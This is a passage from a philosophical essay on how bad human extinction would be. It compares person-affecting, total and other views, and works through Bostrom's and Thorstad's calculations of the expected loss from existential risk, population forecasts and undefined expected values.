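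The same reasoning applies to a permanent tyranny. Within a few generations, everyone living under it would exist only because of it. If their lives were barely worth living, the regime would not be worse for any of them than a free society, in which other people would have existed instead. Anyone who adopts a strict person-affecting view to avoid counting lives that never begin must also disregard much of the loss from such a regime.

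### Miserable lives and happy lives

Even critics of the total view usually think we should avoid creating people whose lives would be dreadful. A couple who know their child would live briefly and in agony have a strong moral reason not to conceive it. But few people think that a couple who expect a happy child have a moral reason to conceive it for the child's own sake. Philosophers call this combination of judgements the asymmetry.

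One explanation is that creating a miserable child leaves someone with a complaint, whereas not creating a happy child leaves nobody with one. Another compares welfare with promises. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Similarly, we may have a duty to see that any people we create have good lives, but no duty to create people in order to fulfil it.

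The table compares these views. Each possible future contains 1,000 people, none of whom exist in the other futures, and the figures leave out anyone alive now. Losses are measured against the flourishing future.

| Outcome | Loss on the total view | Loss on a strict person-affecting view | Loss if only miserable lives count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a welfare of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone has a welfare of 1 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
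| Everyone has a welfare of −5 | 15,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Extinction | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

On the strict view, even a world of misery involves no loss, because nobody in it would otherwise have existed. The asymmetry corrects this by counting miserable lives against a future while happy lives add nothing. Applied literally, however, it also strangely implies that the absence of future people would always be an improvement, because any long future will contain at least one miserable life. Suppose a future would contain 1,000 people with a welfare of 10 and one person at −10. On the total view, this future has a value of 9,990. If only miserable lives count, its value is −10, so preventing it is a gain of 10.

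To avoid this, a defender of the asymmetry can let happy lives cancel out miserable ones but add no further value. The future's value is then equal to its total welfare if the total is negative, and zero otherwise. The future with one miserable person would be worth zero. But the problem returns when we are uncertain which future will occur. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of a future with total welfare of 1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of one with −100. If happy lives can cancel only the misery in their own possible future, the expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10. If we average the totals first, we get 890, which the rule converts to zero. Preventing these future lives would avoid a harm on the first calculation and make no difference on the second, so it would not make extinction worse on either.

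It is also hard to say what it means for happy lives to add nothing. Suppose present people have a total welfare of 100, and compare these outcomes:

- A: nobody else comes to exist.
- B: one more person exists, with a welfare of 5.
- C: the same additional person exists, with a welfare of 4.

If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, B and C are both as good as A, so they are as good as each other. But B is better than C, since the added person is better off in B and nobody is worse off. Some philosophers therefore say that A is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as B or C.

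John Broome argues that neutrality of this kind is "greedy" because it can cancel out real harms. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) discusses this objection. Consider an outcome D, in which present people have 99 and the additional person has 5. It contains the same people as C and the same total, 104, so suppose the two are equally good. Since C is not worse than A, D is not worse than A either. But D differs from A only in that present people have lost 1 and a happy person exists, so the harm to present people does not make D worse than A.

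The same steps lead to a much more serious conclusion about extinction. Suppose that if humanity survives, present people have 100 between them and 1,000 later people have 5 each, for a total of 5,100. In a second outcome, present people lose everything, but the same 1,000 later people have 5.1 each. The total is again 5,100, so by the same assumption this outcome is as good as survival. It differs from extinction only in containing additional happy people, so it is not better than extinction. Survival is therefore not better than extinction, even though every living person loses everything in extinction.

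Someone could avoid this conclusion by denying that tiny gains to many people can make up for others losing everything. They could also avoid it by counting only the welfare of people alive now, but then the miserable future in the table is again not a loss. Greaves rightly says it is unclear what a person-affecting approach implies about extinction. The claim that only the deaths count is one possible version of that approach, and the asymmetry alone does not imply it.

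### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows, and classifies views about extinction by where its badness lies. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad insofar as it causes suffering or involuntary early death. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, nothing else about it is bad, while on a further-loss view, the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

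| How humanity ends | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violent catastrophe | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths | Worse still, because of what never happens afterwards | The process is bad but the resulting condition is better |
| A sudden and painless death for everyone | Bad if death harms the person who dies | Bad even if death does not harm the person who dies | Most would condemn the killing but prefer the resulting condition |
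| Everyone freely chooses not to have children | Not bad | Possibly very bad | An improvement |

The views differ most clearly in the bottom row. Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone refused to have children. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, would not object if the choice were truly voluntary and nobody suffered from it.

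The philosopher David Benatar is the best-known pro-extinctionist. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone exists who is deprived of it. An empty world would then contain something good and nothing bad, while an inhabited one contains both. Benatar rejects killing as a way to reach an empty world and argues instead that people should stop having children.

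Torres's classes identify the source of the badness but give little indication of its size. A further-loss theorist might think that the end of humanity adds only slightly to the tragedy of eight billion deaths, or that it adds a loss a million times greater. The total view is one of several further-loss views.

An equivalence theorist also has to say which deaths count. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. If 10¹⁶ people would live in the future and 1 per cent of them would die young, there would be 10¹⁴ early deaths. If we simply counted early deaths across all of history, extinction now would therefore prevent far more than it caused. One could reply that those people would also have had lives worth living, but this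 lets the good in future lives offset the bad. One could instead refuse to count anyone who would exist only if humanity survived, but then a future of misery would be no reason for concern either.

### Grounds that do not add up possible lives

Several philosophers think that the end of humanity would be a distinctive loss but do not measure it by the number of people who would have lived. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes one such proposal, from Robert Adams's 1989 review of Parfit's book. Adams thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity, which he describes as a vast project, or network of overlapping projects, that people generally share. It includes the search for knowledge, the hope for a more just society, artistic and cultural traditions, and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren.

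Extinction would end the project, so on Adams's account it is a loss even if nobody is deprived of existence. The account still presupposes a valuable future, but the value lies in continuing something worthwhile rather than in a large sum of welfare. A permanent tyranny that suppressed inquiry and justice could ruin the project even if billions of people went on living. Continuity with the past matters too, so a flourishing civilisation of unrelated beings would not fully replace ours. The weakness of the proposal is its claim that the project is shared. Someone with no interest in it could ask why it should bind them. To the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, the human adventure also seemed worth continuing, but he treated this as a personal preference.

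Samuel Scheffler begins with what later generations do for people alive today. He asks us to imagine living out our normal lives knowing that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. In another version, everyone has become infertile and the last generation is growing old. Scheffler conjectures that many activities would then seem pointless to us. Someone looking for a cure for cancer might give up if the cure were decades away, and people might also lose interest in political reform, scholarship or art. If he is right, the value of our own lives depends on our assuming that others will live after us.

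This gives a person-affecting theorist a reason to care about extinction, since the harm falls on existing people. But this harm comes from *expecting* humanity to end, so an unforeseen catastrophe that killed everyone painlessly tonight would not cause it. The argument also depends mainly on the next few generations, because few people find their work pointless on learning that the Sun will eventually die. And it presupposes that later people will live well enough to benefit from what we do, since a cancer researcher would take little comfort in her patients' descendants surviving only to be tortured.

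Scheffler later added reasons that do not depend on anyone's present attachments. As Fanciullo quotes him, we have reason to extend the chain of generations "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". Frick defends a similar view, that humanity has *final* value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art, a culture or a natural wonder may be. The appropriate response to such a thing is to help preserve it. This does not require us to maximise the number of people, just as preserving a language does not require us to maximise the number of its speakers.

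Frick's account therefore avoids much of what people find implausible in the total view. It also gives no basis for multiplying the loss by 10¹⁶. If ten million people flourishing in every century would preserve what is valuable about humanity, a population a thousand times larger need not preserve a thousand times as much. The account still requires the future to be good, because Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state" and accepts that the reason to preserve it may give way if future lives would be very bad.

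It is also unclear what we should preserve. Finneron-Burns notes in *'Humanity'* that philosophers use the word in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. If the valuable thing is a biological species, intelligent machines could not carry it on, but they perhaps could if it is the capacity for reason and morality. Clifton explores the second kind of answer and considers whether the value of rational activity explains why extinction is bad. On that account, a valuable future has to contain people or other beings who can use their reason, so losing a dystopia that prevented this would be less bad than losing a utopia, even if the dystopia contained more happiness.

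Fanciullo argues that all views of this kind face a problem when future lives are slightly bad. He imagines one future in which every life is barely not worth living and another in which every life is barely worth living. He then turns one future into the other by changing one life at a time, and compares each mixture with extinction.

Suppose there are 1,000 future lives, each with a welfare of either −1 or 1, and humanity's survival has an additional value of 50. With 480 good lives and 520 bad ones, total welfare is −40 and the overall value is 10. This future would be better than extinction even though most people in it had lives not worth living. A defender of the additional value could say that it counts only if total welfare is positive. But then increasing the number of good lives from 500 to 501 raises the overall value from 0 to 52. Fanciullo considers such restrictions arbitrary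 and concludes that we should measure the value of the future by welfare alone.

The defender could avoid the sudden jump by letting the additional value grow gradually as welfare rises above zero, so that a future with a total welfare of 2 gains only a little and a flourishing one gains all 50. This fits Frick's emphasis on flourishing better than a fixed bonus for survival does. Fanciullo could still ask why the growth should begin exactly at zero, but the defender can reasonably answer that a population whose lives are on balance not worth living is not flourishing at all.

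Finneron-Burns rejects additional value of this kind as a reason why extinction would be *wrong*. In her earlier paper, *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The objections that count are those that individuals can make on their own behalf. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

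- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause various psychological traumas.

On Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's contractualist account, human extinction would be wrong only because of the pain, death or psychological trauma it caused existing people. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to object, and an individual can object to the loss of civilisation only because of its effects on them. Her account therefore presupposes that present people's remaining lives have value, but not that the far future does. It implies that extinction would not be wrong if everyone willingly stopped having children and nobody suffered from it. Such an extinction might still be bad, since a contractualist can think that the world has become worse without thinking that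 anyone has acted wrongly. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that nothing in contractualism rules out claims by possible people. They are right that excluding those claims requires a further assumption, though it is a natural one in a theory based on what people can justify to each other.

Kaczmarek and Beard have also argued that we owe it to the dead to prevent extinction. In a 2020 passage that Fanciullo quotes, they say that past people made grave sacrifices for later generations, and that these sacrifices will be worthwhile only if those generations exist and have lives worth living. Hear This Idea connects the thought to the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born.

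This argument presupposes that at least some future lives will be good, although it does not depend on how many there are. It also leaves unclear when the debt would be paid. Someone who built a hospital or fought for the vote in 1900 has already benefited several generations, and may never have thought about the year one million. Fanciullo finds Finneron-Burns's criticisms of the argument convincing. At most, the duty seems to give us a reason to let earlier people's projects achieve their aims, which might take a few centuries, or might never end if each generation makes new sacrifices for the next.

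One further ground depends less on how well people's lives go. If humans are the only beings in the universe that can act for moral reasons, their extinction would leave it without any. The German philosopher Hans Jonas thought this gave us a duty to preserve the possibility of life that can act morally. His argument presupposes that the continued existence of moral responsibility is valuable. A poor and often unhappy society could preserve that value, but machines that could not act for reasons would not.

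### Counting the living and counting everyone

The choice between these views changes the expected loss by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the eight billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, and 10¹⁶ people could live in the future (Bostrom's figure for a billion more years on Earth).

| What counts | Loss if extinction happens | Expected loss at 1 per cent |
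|---|---|---|
| Deaths of living people | 8 billion deaths | 80 million deaths |
| Remaining years of living people | 320 billion years | 3.2 billion years |
| Possible lives, each counting fully | 10¹⁶ lives | 10¹⁴ lives |
| Living people, plus possible lives at a millionth of the weight | Equivalent of 18 billion lives | Equivalent of 180 million lives |

If possible lives count as much as existing ones, the expected loss is more than a million times as large as it is when only deaths count. The future makes up more than half of the loss unless a possible life has less than about 0.8 millionths of the weight of an existing one. Someone who thinks that possible people matter only a little, but in proportion to their number, will therefore reach nearly the same priorities as someone who accepts the total view. Frick's account avoids this result because the value it describes does not increase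 in proportion to the number of people.

Eighty million expected deaths is still a very large loss. A programme that cost 100 billion dollars and reduced the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would prevent 8 million expected deaths at 12,500 dollars each, much less than rich countries often pay to prevent a death. A government that cared only about living people could have good reason to fund it.

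But if only living people counted, distributing bed nets against malaria would save more lives per dollar than the programme. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) uses bed nets as an approximate upper bound on how much near-term good a given sum can do, and in 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life this way at about 5,000 dollars. With 10¹⁶ possible lives included, the programme would save 10¹³ of them in expectation, at one cent each.

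A loss function that counts only living people also gives no special weight to extinction. A 10 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills 800 million people has the same expected death toll as a 1 per cent chance of one that kills everyone.

The two ways of counting can even recommend opposite actions. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to develop AI far more capable than people if we count only the interests of those alive now. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without it, and that with it medicine could hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases their life expectancy as long as

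(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed gain. If successful development gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to about 33 per cent.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

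Suppose that launching now carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and that waiting ten years would reduce it to 9 per cent. Launching now gives living people an expected 0.90 × 1,400 = 1,260 years each. If their yearly risk of death stays at 1 in 40 while they wait, about 22 per cent of them die before the launch, and their expected years fall to about 1,000 each. Waiting therefore loses them about 260 years each, or roughly 2 trillion years in total. On the total view, waiting also saves 1 per cent of 10¹⁶ lives. At 70 years each, that is 7,000 trillion years, more than 3,000 times what the living would lose.

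## How large the expected loss is

If every possible life counts, most of the loss from extinction depends on how many people would otherwise have lived. The figure of 10¹⁶ lives is the smallest of three estimates in Bostrom's 2013 paper. The calculations below use his assumptions that possible lives have full weight and would be good.

### How many people there could be

For his smallest estimate, Bostrom supposes that the Earth supports one billion people for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. His next estimate adds planets around other stars. If one reachable star in a thousand has a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, the future could contain 10³⁴ years of biological human life. For his largest estimate, he assumes that most future minds will be emulations, which are detailed simulations of human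 brains running on computers. That gives 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

Bostrom then multiplies these figures by very small reductions in risk. A millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a reduction of that size is worth

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

or a hundred million lives. In his second example, he gives the estimate of 10⁵² lives only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation. He considers a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰, and says that it is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. But 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁵⁰ is 10³⁰, so his figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. The slip does not affect his argument, since either number is far larger than anything else a person could hope to achieve.

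*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists several other estimates, including figures from Greaves and MacAskill. Each uses the same method, multiplying the number of people a region could support by how long people could live there.

| Estimate | Lives per century | Duration | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ |
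| Earth (Bostrom) | 10⁹ | 1 billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 500 million years | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Solar System (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ | 10 billion years | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ | 10 trillion years | 10³⁶ |

Greaves and MacAskill's figure for one galaxy is larger than Bostrom's biological estimate of 10³² lives for the whole reachable universe, because they assume a much denser population and a duration ten thousand times as long. With this many lives at stake, even expensive precautions look cheap per life saved. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s cost 14 cents for each life it could be expected to save.

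These totals are the number of people who could live if humanity filled the available space and survived for the whole period. They measure the expected loss only if humanity would reach such a future as long as it avoided extinction.

### Why delay matters less than risk

A future this large might seem to make speed urgent, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated the loss from delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He took it to contain 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. At a hundred years per life, every second of delay loses more than 10¹³ possible lives.

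If the people were computer simulations, the loss would be larger. Bostrom assumed that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷ operations a second. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, so each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ lives.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that people who want to maximise total welfare should care far more about safety than about speed. A delay loses only the first part of a very long future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout. A ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of its value. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain 1 per cent of its value, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. Bostrom likewise says that a reduction of one percentage point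 would justify a delay of at least ten million years.

The comparison between delay and extinction depends on how long humanity's future would last. Population size doesn't affect the comparison, because a larger population increases the loss from delay and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. If humanity could expect only another thousand years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten years.

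### When the future might end anyway

An asteroid that kills everyone next year takes away only the future that humanity would otherwise have had. If another such catastrophe would probably have followed within a few centuries, the expected loss from the asteroid is far fewer than 10¹⁶ lives.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines this point with what he calls the Simple Model, which he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − r, through the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

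v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, this comes to 0.8v/0.2 = 4v, so extinction now would lose four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1 per cent it would lose 999 centuries' worth. Thorstad applies these risks to the estimates in the table. A 20 per cent risk reduces Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth to 4 billion.

Now suppose people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. Their chance of getting through this century rises by fr. If they do get through it, they gain this century's value, v, and enter the next century with the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these are worth

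v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The gain from reducing the risk is therefore fr × v/r = fv, since the risk r cancels out. In a more dangerous world, halving the risk saves humanity more often, but each rescue is worth proportionally less because another catastrophe is likely to follow.

| Risk per century | Value of the future | Value if people halve this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 4v | 4.5v | 0.5v |
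| 2 per cent | 49v | 49.5v | 0.5v |
| 0.1 per cent | 999v | 999.5v | 0.5v |

Even removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) gains only v, the value of one century. That is still a great deal, since if the century contains ten billion lives, cutting its risk by a tenth is worth a billion of them. But the very small reductions in Bostrom's examples no longer look valuable. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its current level would be worth a hundredth of one life, and Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

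In this model, with a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about six years rather than ten million. Going from 20 to 19 per cent removes one twentieth of this century's risk, which gains 0.05v. The present century is worth 0.8v in expectation, so the gain equals about six years of it.

On the Simple Model, cutting existential risk by a given proportion is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Cutting it by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Reducing the risk by d gains dv/r, so one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent. Both results conflict with the common argument that reducing existential risk is more important the higher the risk is.

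### Risk in one century and risk over all time

Bostrom's multiplication assumes that a reduction of 10⁻⁸ in existential risk gives humanity an extra 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the whole billion years. Thorstad points out that this must be a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in that period. If the risk in each century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

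For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk per century has to be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million). Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent, about a hundred thousand times higher. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk in every century, and nobody alive today can influence most of those centuries.

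The difference is very large if people can affect only their own century. With Bostrom's billion people on Earth (v = 10⁹ lives) and a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ gains 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹/0.2 = 50 lives, compared with the hundred million in his calculation.

Thorstad calls the use of cumulative risk a mistake. This is a fair criticism of how people use the calculation, but the multiplication itself is correct if surviving the present danger would secure the whole billion years. Anyone who quotes the figure of a hundred million lives is assuming that it would, and should defend the assumption.

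Thorstad makes the same correction to an estimate published by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending 250 billion dollars on protection against engineered and natural diseases, and assumed that it would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level. They also assumed that ten billion people would be alive at any time for a million years, which gives 10¹⁶ years of life. The high end of their estimates was 0.02 such catastrophes per century. On these figures, the spending would save 0.01 × 0.02 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹² years of life, at a cost of 12.5 cents per year.

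The calculation leaves out every danger except biological risk. Suppose the total risk is 20 per cent per century and biological risk makes up two percentage points of it. If the spending reduces biological risk in every future century, the cost rises to about 50 dollars per year of life saved. If it reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is 250 dollars. Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about 100 dollars, so the corrections are large enough to change which programme a donor should choose. At 250 dollars, the spending would still be worthwhile by the standards of many governments, which value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

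### Growth and lasting protection

In the Simple Model, all centuries are equally valuable. But if humanity grows in number or becomes happier, later centuries will be worth more than this one, so surviving to reach them matters more. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad lets the value of the nth century grow in proportion to n, n² or n³. The cubic case could describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a fixed speed, since the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

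| Growth in value | Risk of 20 per cent | Risk of 2 per cent | Risk of 0.2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth can make the value enormous, but only if the risk is low. With cubic growth, raising the risk from 0.2 to 20 per cent reduces the value by a factor of more than a million, because humanity would rarely survive long enough to benefit from the growth.

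The exception is exponential growth, which can make the expected value of the future infinite. This happens whenever a(1 − r) is at least 1, where r is the risk per century and each century is worth a times as much as the one before. At a risk of 20 per cent, growth of 25 per cent per century, or less than a quarter of 1 per cent per year, is enough. Thorstad rejects the assumption that such growth could continue for ever. If income per person grew at 2.1 per cent a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. He adds that a person with a million times as much money as someone else does not have a million times as much well-being.

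Protection could also last longer than a century. On the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next N centuries adds N times v, so an institution that kept humanity completely safe for 500 years would be worth 5v. Reducing the risk by a fraction f in every future century adds

f/(1 − f) × v/r

If the risk is 20 per cent, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five ninths of v, and permanently cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45v. The value grows without limit as the fraction cut, f, approaches 1, but Thorstad says he knows of no proposal that could eliminate existential risk for ever.

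### A time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that any civilisation goes through a dangerous period between acquiring the power to destroy itself and learning to control that power. If it survives this "time of perils", it becomes much safer. Ord and several other writers think humanity is in such a period now.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in this century and in the next, and then falls permanently to 0.01 per cent. The safe period is worth v × 0.9999/0.0001 = 9,999v to anyone who reaches it. If humanity survives the present century, its prospects are worth

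v + 0.8v + 0.8 × 9,999v = 8,001v

where the terms are this century, the next one, and an 80 per cent chance of reaching safety. Without any action, the chance of surviving the present century is 0.80, so the future is worth 0.80 × 8,001v, or about 6,401v. If people cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, it is worth 0.82 × 8,001v, or about 6,561v. The gain is 160v. With a constant risk of 20 per cent, the same action would gain 0.1v, which is 1,600 times less.

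The result requires the dangerous period to be short and the later risk to be very low. Thorstad calculates the gain from the same action under different assumptions:

| Risk after the dangerous period | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1 per cent | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
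| 0.01 per cent | 160v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

He compares a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it on each day of a year. The first has a 64 per cent chance of reaching Monday and good reason to spend a lot on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and so soon. Pessimists think new technology makes the present dangerous, but later technology will be even more powerful, so their reasoning suggests that the danger will increase. He considers three reasons to expect it to decrease instead.

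One reason given for expecting existential risk to fall is that humanity will become wiser. Sagan and Ord both hope for this, but Thorstad finds little detail about how it would happen or how much difference it would make. He considers international unity as a test case. A country with 5 per cent of the world's population, acting for its own citizens, has a twentieth as much reason to prevent extinction as a united world would. Unity could therefore make prevention about twenty times as important to those in charge, but the reply depends on the risk falling by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

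Another reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic growth model, in which consumption increases existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. If they allocate resources optimally, the risk can eventually fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that pessimists mostly fear new technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can create dangers of its own. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. He adds that governments tend to underspend on protection that also benefits every other country and future generations.

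The remaining reason is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. This would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risk. A settlement on Mars would offer much less protection against hostile machines, or against an engineered disease that travellers could carry there. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but building them would take millennia, which is too long because the dangerous period has to be short.

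These objections show that the case for a time of perils is unproven, but an expected value also includes possibilities that are probably false. Suppose someone gives a probability of only 10 per cent to the example with two dangerous centuries, and 90 per cent to a constant risk of 20 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.1 × 160v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 16v. The time of perils would contribute less than 0.1v only if its probability were below 1 in 1,600. Thorstad's arguments do not seem strong enough to justify a probability that low. He also sets aside some pessimists' argument that advanced artificial intelligence could bring the world under a single authority able to manage all other risks.

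Uncertainty about the level of risk does not always justify a high estimate of the value of prevention. Suppose someone is unsure whether the constant risk per century is 20 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and thinks the lower figure has a 10 per cent chance of being right. This uncertainty raises the expected loss from extinction from 4v to about 1,000v, but cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is still worth fv, because it is worth fv at either level. The value of prevention becomes very large only if the risk might be high now and low later.

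### How many people there are likely to be

A long future could also contain few people. Thorstad contrasts the estimates of capacity with demographers' forecasts. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and in many countries the average has been below 2 for decades.

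Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected these trends into the distant future. If the average settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Extinction would then prevent about 3 × 10¹⁰ lives, less than 1/300,000 of Bostrom's smallest estimate. Because that loss is so much smaller, lesser disasters matter more by comparison. Thorstad reports that a war or famine in the coming decades might prevent between a tenth and a hundredth as many future lives as extinction would.

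Projections of birth rates over thousands of years are very uncertain. Birth rates might recover if groups that have many children become a larger share of the population, or if new technology makes children easier to raise. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling even in the groups where they are highest, and that washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. These are good reasons to think a recovery unlikely. But even a 1 per cent chance that the population would recover and fill the Earth for a billion years would contribute 10¹⁴ expected lives. For the population to last that long, the risk of extinction would also have to be very low.

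Population growth matters even for writers who expect rapid expansion into space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that begins to settle the stars in a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. He compared spending a million dollars on improving health today with spending it on making extinction less likely in the next thousand years. With his figures, preventing extinction is better if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent per century.

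Tarsney assumed that settlers move on from each star at once. Thorstad assumes that a settlement takes about a thousand years to become crowded enough for people to leave, and that the next star is five light years away. The civilisation then expands at 0.5 per cent of the speed of light, and the later risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent per century for reducing existential risk to be better than improving health today. At the level of risk where Tarsney found the two options equal, improving health today becomes about 500 times better.

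### When the expected value does not exist

In these calculations, a small chance of an enormous future often contributes most of the expected loss. Wilkinson argues that if such futures are large enough and not too unlikely, the expected value of the future may not exist.

He begins with three common assumptions: a life has the same value whenever and wherever someone lives it, the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and a prospect is better the higher its expected value. To see how they can fail together, consider what decision theorists call the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the outcome has a value of 2ⁿ/n, which is positive when n is odd and negative when n is even. Multiplying each value by its probability of 1/2ⁿ gives

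1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum of the terms approaches 0.69. Taking two positive terms for each negative one gives a sum that approaches 1.04, and other orders can give any total. The possible outcomes have no correct order, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson describes a prospect for humanity's future that is more realistic than the Pasadena game but raises the same difficulty. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so groups of settlements in different galaxies will eventually be unable to affect one another, and a disaster in one group could not reach the rest. Suppose each group sometimes dies out and sometimes founds a new one, and is at least as likely to found one as to die out.

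Suppose there is one settlement at first, and in each period every settlement is equally likely to die out or to become two. The expected number of settlements is one in every later period. They are certain to die out eventually, so the total amount of life is always finite, but its expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. If life in these settlements might be either good or bad on average, the expected value is an infinite positive amount minus an infinite negative amount, which is undefined even if good lives are much more likely than bad ones.

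Wilkinson represents such a future by a simpler distribution that he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value x is

p(x) = a/(b + |x|√|x|)

for some positive constants a and b. When x is large, x × p(x) is close to a/√x, so the outcomes between zero and some large value M contribute about 2a√M to the average. Making M a hundred times larger makes the contribution about ten times larger, without end. The negative outcomes do the same in the other direction.

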